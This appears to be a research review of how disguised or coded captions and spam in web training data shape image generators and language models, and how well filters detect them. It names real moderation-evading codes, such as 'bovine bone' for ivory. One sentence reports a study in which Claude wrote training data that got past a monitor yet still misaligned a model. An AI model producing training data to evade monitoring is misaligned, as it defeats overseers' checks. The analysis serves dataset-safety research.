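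The link to web captions is less clear for Stable Diffusion 3.5, because its developers used a model to recaption images, applied NSFW classifiers and ranked images by attractiveness. If the gap between women and men survives recaptioning, the captioning model may have reproduced it, or the ranking may favour pictures of scantily dressed women. Outsiders can't check either explanation because the developers haven't disclosed the training data.

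Another possible cause is the reward models that many developers use to improve a generator after it has learned from captions. Reward models score how good a picture is. PickScore, for example, learned from people's choices between generated pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) left three generators unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which each picture starts, step by step, to raise the reward model's score. The prompts were plain, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone".

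Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as NSFW by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The prompt and the generator stayed the same, so the increase came from the reward model. Captions may still have contributed indirectly, because PickScore's developers built it on a CLIP model and the generator must already be able to draw such pictures. But a researcher who found a sexualised response to a harmless word in a commercial product could easily blame the training captions for an effect of the reward model.

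### What would separate disguise from the alternatives

All these associations could have arisen without disguised captions. The explicit results of Birhane's searches might come from openly labelled pornography, or from pornographic sites that caption a picture with only a performer's name and nationality. Such a caption is true but leaves out the sexual content, so the image-text pair looks the same as one whose caption conceals the picture's purpose. The caption isn't a disguise, though, because every visitor knows the site is pornographic.

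A CLIP model would learn the same thing from an image and its caption whether the caption was meant to attract viewers or to avoid notice, but the two practices probably affect different words. Pornographic sites want to be found, so they use the words people search for, including nationalities and ordinary words for women. A community that wants to avoid notice has more reason to borrow words from an unrelated subject, as the vaccine groups did with dance parties. The studies above tested only the first kind of word, so they would not have shown whether disguised posts had changed what a model draws for "gardening club".

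Researchers could separate some of the causes without training a model. For a word such as "Latina", they could have people rate how explicit the images are in a random sample whose captions contain the word, and do the same for the images that the search page returns. If the search results were far more explicit, the retrieval model would be adding to the association already in the captioned images. Researchers could then sort the explicit image-caption pairs by whether the caption has sexual terms, has only a name or nationality, or comes from a community with a documented code.

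Finding out what each group teaches a model would require several models, identical except for their training data:

| Change to the training data | What it would reveal if the model made the unwanted association less often |
|---|---|
| Remove explicit images with openly sexual captions | The effect of open labelling |
| Remove explicit images captioned only with a name or nationality | The effect of bare but honest captions |
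| Remove the posts of communities known to disguise them | The effect of the disguised posts |
| Keep those posts but give them accurate captions | The effect of the disguised wording, apart from the pictures |
| Remove the same number of random pairs | How much results vary by chance |

Each model would need its own text encoder, trained from scratch on the same data, so that it couldn't inherit associations from OpenAI's CLIP. The researchers would also have to leave out reward models and have people judge the results. They should test the community's own phrases alongside similar phrases that no community has used to disguise content.

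The effect of rare phrases would still be hard to measure. Girrbach and colleagues excluded words that appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M because their figures would have been unreliable, and a small community's phrase could easily fall below that threshold. If removing the community's posts changed nothing, the posts might be harmless or there might be too few to measure their effect. Adding, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 real posts to otherwise identical training sets would show how many it takes before a model begins to connect the phrase with what the community was hiding.

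## What language models know about coded words

A language model's knowledge of coded words is easier to test than an image generator's because a language model can answer questions about a word. The tests measure three abilities, and a model may have some without the others. A model trained on ivory listings might continue the phrase "bovine bone" with an exact weight and a high price, because those words appeared with it in training. It might tell a user who asks that some sellers use the phrase to mean ivory. It might also read a new listing and judge whether the seller means ivory or cattle bone. Predicting the weight and price only requires having seen the words together, so a model could do that well and still be unable to state the hidden meaning or notice it in use.

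Most of the evidence concerns related kinds of text, such as web spam, dog whistles and extremist slang, so it applies to disguised captions by analogy. A collection of restaurant reviews is a closer match, because some reviewers were hiding their criticism from the people they criticised.

### Web spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, and the model receives a number for each. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. This method splits a large sample of text into single bytes, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, and merges them into a new piece. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the developer's chosen size, about 200,000 pieces for GPT-4o. In English, pieces normally aren't merged across spaces, so "bovine bone" would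 be at least two tokens. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can become one token if it is common enough in the sample.

A vocabulary is therefore a partial record of what the sample contained. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes a press report from GPT-4o's release that said more than 90 of the model's 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled all 1,600-plus Chinese tokens with at least three characters and classed 773 as polluted.

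| Kind of token | Number | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% |
| Pornography | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% |
| Odd or out of place | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial game servers | 14 | 0.8% |
| Total | 773 | 46.6% |

Many of these phrases are open advertisements, such as "everyday lottery", but others look innocent. The team learned only by searching the web that "green grass" is the name of a well-known piece of pornographic software. When labellers were unsure about a phrase, they judged it by the text it appears with, much as a model does. Their instructions were to look at the first five Google results and count the phrase as pornography or gambling if at least three were of that kind.

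The total also includes phrases like "watch online" and "free video", which plenty of honest sites use. Pornography and gambling alone account for about 41% of the total. An innocent name is also not proof of a disguise. Gambling and pornographic sites need customers to find them, and nobody has shown that the makers of "green grass" picked the name to mislead moderators.

The other vocabularies that Zhang and colleagues examined contained much less spam. Of the nine, the open model BLOOM's was the next worst, with 118 spam tokens, or 1.7% of its long Chinese tokens. The vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had none.

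### Phrases that GPT-4o could not repeat

Zhang and colleagues next asked OpenAI's models to explain each token and, separately, to repeat it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the explanations, and a repetition counted as correct only if every character matched.

| Model | Explained: normal tokens | Explained: polluted tokens | Repeated: normal tokens | Repeated: polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
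| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4o failed nearly half the time when asked to repeat coded Chinese phrases. Repeating a phrase doesn't require understanding it, so these failures don't show that GPT-4o can't understand coded Chinese. GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary has no single tokens for these phrases, repeated every one. Its tokenizer splits "green grass" into smaller pieces that appeared in many other training texts, whereas GPT-4o receives the whole phrase as one token. If that token rarely appeared in training, the model has learned almost nothing about it. Researchers call such tokens undertrained.

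Most of GPT-4o's failures are therefore probably due to the token rather than the obscurity of the phrase. GPT-4 Turbo's results give a better idea of the effect of obscurity. Its explanations were only 14 percentage points worse for the polluted phrases than for the normal ones.

Some phrases are common enough to get their own token but still end up undertrained. This may be because OpenAI built the tokenizer from an uncleaned sample, then removed much of the spam before training the model. OpenAI has not said so. Its open models use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer, and *gpt-oss*, the documentation for those models, says that OpenAI filtered their training data for harmful content. The only subject the document singles out is hazardous biology.

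Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the phrases were present in the first and largest stage of training but missing from the later stages, when developers teach a model to answer questions. They illustrate this with a news page from mC4, a public dataset of web text. The news is normal, but the top and bottom of the page are full of spam, and one gambling phrase appears 67 times. A model trained on many such pages would learn that gambling phrases follow one another but not what they mean, because the pages don't explain them. This would account for the team's observation that GPT models given one polluted token tend to produce others. The team shows examples of this behaviour but doesn't count how often it happens.

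The forum post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes a test relevant to both explanations. A model that receives a whole phrase as one number, or token, can't use the phrase's characters to work out its meaning, so a correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in training. GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary as GPT-oss, was asked to translate about 50 such tokens, four times each. It translated some correctly every time and others never. At least some of the spam phrases must therefore have survived any cleaning of the training data, and others may not have.

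OpenAI's models were also more likely to correctly translate phrases that had more search hits on GitHub, a code-sharing site (a rank correlation of about 0.45). Some GitHub projects contain spam, but others contain lists of phrases for moderators to block, so a model could have learned a phrase from people who were trying to filter it out. But the correlation is moderate, and phrases that are common on GitHub may simply be common everywhere.

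### Estimating the spam in the training data

Byte-pair encoding merges the most common pieces first, so a token with a low number is generally more frequent than one with a high number. Zhang and colleagues used this to work backwards from a token's number *i* to its frequency *F*, with a formula of the type

*F*(*i*) = *A* × *i*^*b*

where *b* is negative. They estimated *A* and *b* from four public datasets in which they could count the tokens. Then they tried the method on mC4, which they could also check by hand. The method put the polluted share of the Chinese text at 3.13%, and the true figure was 2.14%. So it got the order of magnitude right but overestimated by nearly half.

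Researchers estimated how much of GPT-4o's Chinese training data came from web pages that mention a particular Japanese pornographic actress. Her Chinese name is a single token, and from its ID number, 185,946, they estimated that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. Because pages that mention her also contain a great deal of other text, they concluded that these pages made up a much larger share, about 0.5%.

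As a check, they mixed pages of this kind into the Pile, a public dataset, at a share of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer on the mixture. The name became token 181,497, close to its real number, while larger or smaller shares gave clearly different numbers. The test is clever but not conclusive, because the Pile is mostly English, so 0.5% of it is not equivalent to 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese text. The calculation also describes the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's.

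Zhang and colleagues say that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as the polite Chinese word for "hello", but this probably overstates the difference. "Hello" is token 188,633, within 1.5% of the name's token number, so the formula should give the two nearly the same frequency. The factor of 2.6 seems to come mainly from length, since the method weights each token by its size and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. If so, the name takes up more of the text but isn't much more common.

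### Explaining a hidden meaning

The spam tests involved awkward tokens as well as obscure meanings. Dog whistles mostly avoid the token problem because they tend to be ordinary words. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, collected 340 dog whistles from research, news coverage and community wikis, and asked GPT-3 what they meant. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and some hinted at a hidden meaning by asking what the word "secretly" means.

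| Prompt | Answers that gave the hidden meaning |
|---|---|
| No definition, no hint | 8.5% |
| Hint only | 29.6% |
| Definition only | 43.7% |
| Definition and hint | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80% of the dog whistles in at least one answer, so it had some knowledge of most of them, but it rarely offered that meaning without a hint. This is reasonable for a word like "cosmopolitan", which usually means "worldly" and only sometimes serves as a code for Jewish people. But a developer who only asks a model what a word means may wrongly conclude that it has never learned the code. A hint could also lead a model to invent a hidden meaning for an innocent word, which the developer could mistake for knowledge. The experiment doesn't measure how often GPT-3 would do this, because it tested only words that have a hidden meaning.

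For phrases from mainstream politics, 56% of answers were correct, compared with 29% for phrases from the internet. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles itself, it also did better on the political ones, naming 69% of those in their collection but only 13% of the online ones.

A later study found that models newer than GPT-3 also need help with the language of closed communities. For *IYKYK* (2026), De Kock, Riabi and colleagues gathered 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. They asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to define 300 words from each forum and had experts mark the answers. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the prompt gave only the word and a definition of in-group language, compared with 90.3% when it gave full instructions, the forum's name and ideology, and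 ten posts containing the word.

With ten posts in the prompt, the model can work out a meaning it never learned in training. The experiment therefore tests inference more than stored knowledge, and ten posts scattered through a training set might not have the same effect. Without the posts in the prompt, the model could badly misread a term. In one Incels post, it took "roping", the forum's word for suicide, to mean forming romantic relationships.

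Stormfront's words were harder, and the share of correct definitions reached only 73.5% with ten posts. De Kock and colleagues attribute this to the forum's acronyms and symbols, whose meaning can't be inferred from the surrounding sentences. For "apache", which the forums use in a transphobic meme, all ten posts happened to be about actual helicopters. A community that disguises its captions well would create this difficulty on purpose. If a "Dance Party" group's captions were all about dancing, a model given ten of them would have no evidence of another meaning.

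### Noticing a code in use

Moderators and dataset builders usually need to work out whether a text contains coded words without having a list of suspicious words to check. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) splits this task into deciding whether a sentence contains a dog whistle, picking out the words, and explaining them. Of the 100 sentences used, 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 contained the same kind of word used innocently, and 25 contained neither. GPT-4's accuracy was 85.0% for the first step, 59.8% for the second and 54.6% for the third.

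These percentages flatter the model, because "no dog whistle" is the right answer for half of the sentences. A program that always gave that answer would score 50% at every step. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines the share of targets caught with the share of alarms that are right) make it possible to calculate roughly how many of the 50 dog whistles each group handled correctly:

| | Noticed | Picked out | Explained |
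|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 31 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 45 | 19 | 13 |
| Gemini, a few examples in the prompt | 50 | 39 | 37 |

GPT-4 detected nine in ten coded words but could explain only about a quarter. Kruk and colleagues observed that the models often detected a code in a sentence but attributed it to other provocative words there. The crowd workers did worse than either model, even though they could choose from a list of possible answers. Their results illustrate that outsiders miss most codes, which is why the codes work.

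The same models did better with a narrower task. Kruk and colleagues gave them a known dog whistle, its hidden meaning and about ten sentences containing the word, and asked which sentences used it as a code. GPT-4 did this best, and the researchers used the method to collect 16,550 coded examples from Reddit and the US Congress. This method only works for codes that someone has already exposed.

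De Kock and colleagues' experts also sorted 3,050 candidate words from each forum into in-group language and ordinary words. The best of seven models reached an F1 score of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Much of the difference comes from how Incels users build words, adding endings such as "-cel" to almost anything. Without the words that contain the seven most common building blocks, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%. A model can recognise a "-cel" word by its form, but a borrowed phrase such as "bovine bone" has no unusual form to give it away.

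### Restaurant reviews that hide a complaint

Some Chinese-speaking customers on Google Maps write reviews that warn other Chinese speakers but look positive or meaningless to the restaurant, even through translation software. "Newspaper eat", for instance, translates two Chinese syllables that sound like "not tasty" said quickly. For *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 7,744 Chinese reviews of American businesses, 900 of them with coded language. They told four models what coded language is, gave them examples, and asked which reviews contained it.

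| Model | Share of coded reviews caught | Share of flagged reviews that were coded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 80% |

These promising results come from a collection in which coded reviews are far more common than among ordinary reviews. Wan and colleagues found most of the 900 by searching for known codes. When they read 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews, only 19 (0.35%) were coded. If DeepSeek made errors at the same rate on ordinary reviews, it would catch about 280 of the 350 coded ones in every 100,000 but also flag about 3,100 uncoded ones, so only about one flagged review in twelve would be coded.

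Wan and colleagues also had the models guess how many stars the reviewer gave, which indirectly tests whether they understood the code. The models saw each coded review in three versions: as written, with the code translated into plain Chinese, and with the code replaced by a placeholder. The figures are the average squared error in stars, so lower is better.

| Model | Reviews without code | Code as written | Code translated | Code replaced by a placeholder |
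|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.27 | 1.60 |

GPT-5 mini did no better with the coded words than with a placeholder, so it apparently got nothing useful from them. Qwen, a much smaller model, did worse with the code than without it, as if it had read the words literally. DeepSeek did much better with the code than with the placeholder, and translating the code didn't improve its results further, so it seems to have decoded most of what the reviewers meant. The paper's conclusion that current models handle coded language poorly is therefore too broad, even for the models it tested.

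Some codes in the collection aren't disguises. The most frequent one, which appears 102 times, replaces the Chinese word for "of" with a similar-sounding character that means "drip". Writers usually do this to sound cute, so a model that doesn't recognize the code misses nothing important.

### Flagging a statement without understanding it

Fillies and colleagues used the same sentences to test whether language models could detect algospeak and whether they could understand it. They wrote 20 short false statements about COVID-19, such as a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen. A researcher altered each statement with seven techniques, including respelling, emoji, paraphrase and code words. Each technique was applied at five levels, for a total of 700 altered statements. The first level changed the most important word, and each later level changed more of the statement.

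Researchers asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, whether each statement contained misinformation. In a separate test, the models had to restore the original words. For each technique, the researchers estimated how many alterations would make a model fail half the time.

About 2.7 code words were enough to keep GPT-4o mini from detecting half the statements, although a second table in the same paper gives 3.7. About one code word (0.85) was enough to make the model fail to restore the original half the time, so it could flag a statement whose altered words it couldn't decode. Respelling had much less effect. The model still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level of respelling, which is consistent with the difference between algospeak that anyone can read and words with a private meaning.

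The larger models were no better at detecting the disguised statements. Claude and Grok missed half of them at about 1.7 code words per statement, and GPT-4o did so at 2.0. Perhaps the larger models interpreted the altered sentences more literally and found no claim about COVID-19 left in them.

A model can detect a false claim without understanding the code word in it. If someone replaces "oxygen" with a code word in a warning against masks, the model can still recognise the familiar claim from the rest of the sentence. The test of understanding was also strict, because a restored word had to be at least 95% similar to the original, so a good synonym could fail. More importantly, researchers made up the code words, so no model could have learned them from a community's posts. The experiment therefore measures how well models guess at an unfamiliar code. A model might do much better with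 a code that has circulated for years, or much worse if the community also changes the rest of the sentence to fit the disguise, which the researchers did not do.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Firoozfar and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on real TikTok and Bluesky posts, but their scores measure only detection, not whether the model understood the posts.

### Learning from use or from explanations

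A model that can explain a code may have learned it from the people who use it or from the people who expose it. Mendelsohn and colleagues raise both possibilities for GPT-3. Its training data probably included extremist posts, but also articles that list dog whistles with their meanings. The stronger results for political phrases fit the second possibility, since journalists write more about politicians' wording than about forum slang. The results also fit the simpler explanation that political phrases are older and more common. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest training models with and without the texts that expose the codes, which would show where the models learned them.

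A developer's concerns should depend on whether models learn the codes in disguised posts mainly from explanations or can learn them from use alone. In the first case, a model could learn that "bovine bone" can mean ivory without seeing any listings, but it could also fail to learn a code that nobody has exposed, however many posts use it. In the second, it could pick up associations that neither its developer nor any journalist knows about.

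An experiment by De Kock and colleagues bears on learning from use. They further trained XLM-T, a small language model for social media text, by having it fill in hidden words in about nine million posts from each of two forums, Incels and Stormfront. They then taught the original and the retrained versions to rate extremist posts from a separate dataset. In English, the original scored 64.6% at judging how urgently a post called for intervention. The version trained on Incels posts scored 68.1%, the version trained on Stormfront posts 63.8%, and the version trained on both 66.7%. All three retrained versions scored three to four points higher than the original at judging how radical a post was.

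Some of the improvement may come from training on angry forum posts of any kind, since most of the test material was jihadist or far-right and had little to do with Incels. But a further test suggests that the choice of forum also matters, because Stormfront posts improved detection of hate speech against immigrants and Incels posts improved detection of hate speech against women.

This is close to the comparison missing for disguised captions, because the models differ only in whether they trained on a community's posts. But forum members mostly write openly about their beliefs, and de Kock and colleagues think that much of the Incels vocabulary serves to show membership rather than to conceal anything. The training also concentrated on millions of posts from one or two sources, which a web crawl would scatter among billions of other pages. And nobody tested the retrained models on the meaning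 of "roping", so a better score doesn't show that they had learned the forum's codes.

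## Whether alt text can reveal that a caption hides its content

A developer who looks for disguised posts in a training set usually has only each image and its alt text. The alt text alone seldom reveals a disguise, because its writer was trying to prevent that. Comparing the text with the image can expose some false descriptions, but not a concealed purpose, because a caption that hides only the post's purpose still matches the image. No known study has tested a detection method on captions from a community that disguises its posts. These conclusions are therefore based on how the methods work and on tests with ordinary captions or captions that researchers had swapped between images.

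The table applies five methods to two captions that an ivory seller might put under a carving.

| Method | "Bovine bone" (false description) | "Small carved head, 43 grams" (concealed purpose) |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Finds it if the code is on the list, along with honest uses | Has no suspicious word to find |
| Text classifier | Finds it if training covered the code or the words around it | Might react to the exact weight |
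| Similarity filter | Drops it if the score is low enough | Keeps it |
| Model that takes in image and text together | Finds it if it can tell ivory from bone | Accepts the caption as accurate |
| Site, account or comments | May expose it | May expose it |

### How much ordinary captions reveal

Captions leave out much of what pictures show even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) measured this for pictures of children, which child-safety organisations recommend removing from training sets that also contain adult sexual content. They tested more than 20 automatic ways of finding such pictures. People had labelled the images by eye, counting drawings and partly visible bodies as well as photographs.

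One test set had 10,000 pairs from CC3M, the cleaned collection that ALIGN's developers used for comparison. The other had 2,000 pairs from LAION-Face, a collection of face pictures with their original alt text. For each kind of evidence, the table gives the method that found the most children.

| Evidence used | CC3M: children found | CC3M: other images flagged | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: other images flagged |
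|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best caption-only method had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, explain its reasoning before deciding whether the picture probably contained a child. It missed 41% of the children in CC3M and about a third of those in LAION-Face. These were captions whose writers had no reason to conceal a child, so captions written as a disguise should reveal even less.

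Flagging every pair whose caption omits something important in the image would catch many ordinary captions. A caption like "summer at the lake" leaves out the children in the picture without hiding them. Based on the same figures, this rule would flag about four in ten of the CC3M pictures of children.

### Word lists

A word list flags any caption that contains a listed word, so its success depends on which words its compiler chose. In the CC3M test, the words "child" and "children" alone found 10.6% of the pictures of children and flagged only 0.3% of the others. A list of 211 words, including "toddler" and "schoolgirl", found 39.5% and flagged 3.6%. Creţu and colleagues then expanded the list to 556 words by adding ones that often mean something else, such as "munchkin" and "junior". The longer list found 46.0% but flagged 6.7% of the other pictures. Some of their methods also matched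 parts of words, which can cause errors such as flagging "celebration" because it contains "brat".

Borrowed code words are more ambiguous than "munchkin". When Alfino and Roberts searched eBay for known ivory codes, they could identify ivory in only about 1.2% of the advertisements. A list of code words would have to include these codes to find the disguised pieces, but it would then mostly flag honest sellers. Some codes, such as "bovine bone" on eBay UK, would be much more accurate, but a dataset builder can only learn which ones by checking the goods.

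Lists have one advantage for training data that they lack in moderation. A dataset builder can search an old crawl for codes that journalists exposed years later. With a list compiled in 2022, the builder could still find carrot emoji used to mean vaccines in pages crawled that year, even if the groups had since switched to another emoji.

A word list won't catch "small carved head, 43 grams", because each word is harmless on its own. A developer could search for exact weights instead, but people also give weights for jewellery, yarn and coffee.

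### Text classifiers

A text classifier scores the whole caption, so it can use combinations of words that a list would miss. DeepSeek-V3 found more of the pictures of children in CC3M than the 556-word list did, and wrongly flagged slightly fewer pictures. A classifier trained on ivory listings might treat an exact weight beside "bone" as a clue. But it would need examples of disguised captions that someone had already recognised by other means to detect a code that nobody has exposed.

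Developers more often use classifiers for open hostility or sexual wording. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran one such classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. It gives separate probabilities that a text is hateful, aimed at a particular group, or aggressive. At least one of these exceeded 50% for 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-5B captions. They suggest that LAION-5B may have drawn on worse parts of the web crawl, or that its looser similarity threshold let more of this text through.

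They also compared the caption scores with the scores that LAION's NSFW classifier had given the images. The correlation was 0.227 for hateful text, 0.215 for text aimed at a group and 0.076 for aggressive text. Even at 0.227, either score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The text tool rated the captions as probably hateful for about 6% of the images that LAION's classifier rated as probably unsafe, compared with 0.24% of the remaining images. A check for hateful text would therefore have missed about 94% of the probably unsafe images.

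That doesn't mean 94% had innocent captions. The text tool's developers trained it to detect misogyny and racism, not sexual content, so a caption that advertised pornography could score close to zero. The tool may also mistake sexual wording for hate. It gave a hate score of 0.967 to a caption that seems to describe a sadomasochistic scene, and such errors could explain part of the correlation. The audit shows that a hate detector is a poor guide to unsafe images. A comparison with a text classifier for sexual content would better show whether captions conceal explicit pictures.

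Birhane and colleagues also found extremely hostile captions on inoffensive images, roughly the opposite of a disguise, and they recommend filtering text and images together. Text can also pass screening and still alter a model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* with training data that Claude wrote to get past a monitor, and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found the same for false statements that two classifiers almost never flagged.

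### Similarity filters

A similarity filter will drop a false caption only if its CLIP model scores the caption as a poor enough match for the image. That score depends on how wrong the caption looks and on what the model has learned. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on both in *LEMoN*. They replaced 40% of the captions in several datasets with captions from other images, then measured how often a randomly chosen wrong caption got a worse CLIP score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

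For COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions by paid annotators, the figure was 93.8%. It fell to 85.1% for film posters with plot summaries and to 64.1% for chest X-rays, where each wrong report came from another case in the same disease category. For car photographs with naturally occurring errors in the make and year, it was 69.8%. Labeling ivory as bone is more like labeling one car as a similar one than captioning a beach as a train station, so a filter that performs well on swapped COCO captions could still miss most captions that disguise ivory.

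The X-ray experiment also shows how much the filter's own training matters.

| What the filter's CLIP model had learned from | Wrong report scored worse than right one |
|---|---|
| A broad collection of biomedical images and text | 64.1% |
| These X-rays, with 40% of the reports wrong | 76.5% |
| These X-rays, with the correct reports | 88.4% |

The model in the middle row became better at detecting errors even though its training data was full of them. But those errors were swaps, not one wrong phrase repeated with the same kind of picture, so the result offers limited reassurance about consistent false captions. In the invented "ox bone" example, a filter with a cut-off between the two ratios for ivory would drop the seller's pair if the false captions were scattered and keep it if they were consistent.

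A filter may catch a coded caption if its model has never encountered the code, but pass one if the model learned the code from the same web pages. OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check which codes it contained. Even a model that didn't know the code might pass a caption because some of its words are accurate, as CLIP may have done with the astronaut captioned as a housewife.

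Hiding a post's purpose does not create a mismatch between image and caption that the filter can detect. Raising the cut-off would remove more of the vague and careless captions around "girl with a fawn" but leave the eating-disorder post in place.

### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

LEMoN, a method from Zhang and colleagues, adds to the simple similarity score by comparing each pair with others like it. It finds similar images and checks whether their captions resemble the pair's caption, then finds similar captions and checks whether their images resemble the pair's image. This raised the figure for COCO from 93.8% to 95.6% and for the X-rays from 64.1% to 70.4%, but made no real difference on Flickr30k, another set of everyday photographs.

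The team also derived how well the neighbours' images alone should separate wrong captions from right ones. If distances between images vary equally for matching and unrelated images, the formula simplifies to

*P* = Φ( *z*(1 − *p*)*d* / √(2σ²/*k* + *v*(1 − *p*)²*d*²) )

*P* is the chance that a wrong pair scores worse than a right one, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method uses *k* neighbours, of which a share *p* have wrong captions. On average, a share *z* of the neighbours have captions that mean the same as the caption being checked, and *v* is the variance of that share. Unrelated images are on average *d* further apart than matching ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the distances.

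With illustrative values of *k* = 30, *z* = 0.5, *v* = 0.02, *d* = 0.2 and σ = 0.15, *P* is 98% if no neighbours have wrong captions, 92% if 40% do and 60% if 90% do. The method works well when errors are isolated but approaches guesswork when they cluster, as they would among listings that use the same code.

Disguised captions may be even harder to detect than the formula predicts, because it assumes that pictures with the same wrong caption don't look alike. Ivory listings break that assumption. The nearest neighbours of an ivory carving labelled "bovine bone" could be dozens of other ivory carvings with the same label, which would make the caption look right. A correctly labelled carving in real bone might then be the one that looks mislabelled.

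### What a similarity filter removes

A stricter filter might catch more false descriptions, but it would also remove many innocent captions, and it would remove captions about some groups of people more often than others. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied a standard similarity filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and kept the 30% with the highest scores. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words.

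The team also used software to estimate the age and gender of the person in each of about 11,000 images with a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Images of women over 60 passed the filter less often than images of men of the same age, but among children and teenagers, images of boys passed less often than images of girls. English captions passed 48% of the time, more than those in any other common language, and content from sites based outside the West generally passed less often than content from Western sites.

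These differences don't prove that the filter responds to the groups themselves. Some groups may appear more often on sites with careless alt text, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, and software that estimates gender from a face makes mistakes. But either way, a developer who raised the cut-off to catch disguised captions would lose this material.

Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, about 20 percentage points above the next. Their owners sell pictures through search, so they have reason to describe each one literally. A community that hides a purpose behind accurate descriptions writes in much the same style, so its posts would probably pass easily too.

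Among about 400,000 pairs whose websites the researchers could sort by subject, 4,104 came from sites in a category that covers pornography, nudity, extremism and violence. The researchers read these captions by hand and found 211 that were sexually explicit, although CommonPool's developers had already used a text filter to remove such captions. Only 11 of the 211 (5%) passed the similarity filter. Of the other 3,893 pairs, whose captions were not sexually explicit, 1,027 (26%) passed, about five times the rate for the explicit ones.

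This is the closest available evidence that a similarity filter can remove candid captions and keep bland ones, but it is weak. The researchers chose not to look at the images with the most worrying captions, and they checked only English text, so some of the 3,893 may be explicit in other languages. Many of the rest may belong to harmless pictures, such as logos. The explicit captions may have failed the filter because they were strings of search terms that didn't describe anything specific. A bland caption also doesn't disguise an image on a site that openly offers pornography.

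### Image and text together

A vision-language model can process an image and its caption together and answer whether they match. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, LLaVA, an early model of this kind, scored 80.3% on COCO, compared with 93.8% for plain CLIP scores. Newer models do much better. *VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether each caption correctly described its image and used the probability of "yes" as a score. On captions taken from other images, this method reached an F1 score of 0.926, which rose to 0.943 when the model's score was averaged with a CLIP score. The same model reached only 0.655 when it had to compare two image-text pairs and decide how they were related.

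These false descriptions were very easy to spot. In one example, a picture of people playing frisbee had a caption about a giraffe and a zebra. Rejecting "bovine bone" as a caption for ivory is harder, because a model would have to tell polished ivory from polished bone in a small photograph. If the caption says "small carved head", it does match the picture, so a model that checks for a match would correctly pass the post.

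A developer could instead ask the model what a post like this might be for. A model that knows how sellers describe ivory might then point to the exact weight. But the question, like a hint about a coded word, could lead the model to invent hidden meanings, and nobody appears to have measured how often this would happen with web captions.

Combining separate detectors is simpler. For their best results, Creţu and colleagues flagged a pair if either its image or its caption suggested a child. On LAION-Face this recovered nearly half of the children that the image detector had missed, and roughly doubled the false flags. On CC3M it recovered half as well, but the false positive rate more than tripled, to 35.0%. Flagging enough extra images at random to reach the same rate would have raised the share of children found from 87.9% to about 91%, compared with the 93.9% achieved. So more than half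 of the apparent gain on CC3M could have come from flagging more pictures of any kind. (The comparison is rough, because the image model in the combined method could also read the caption.)

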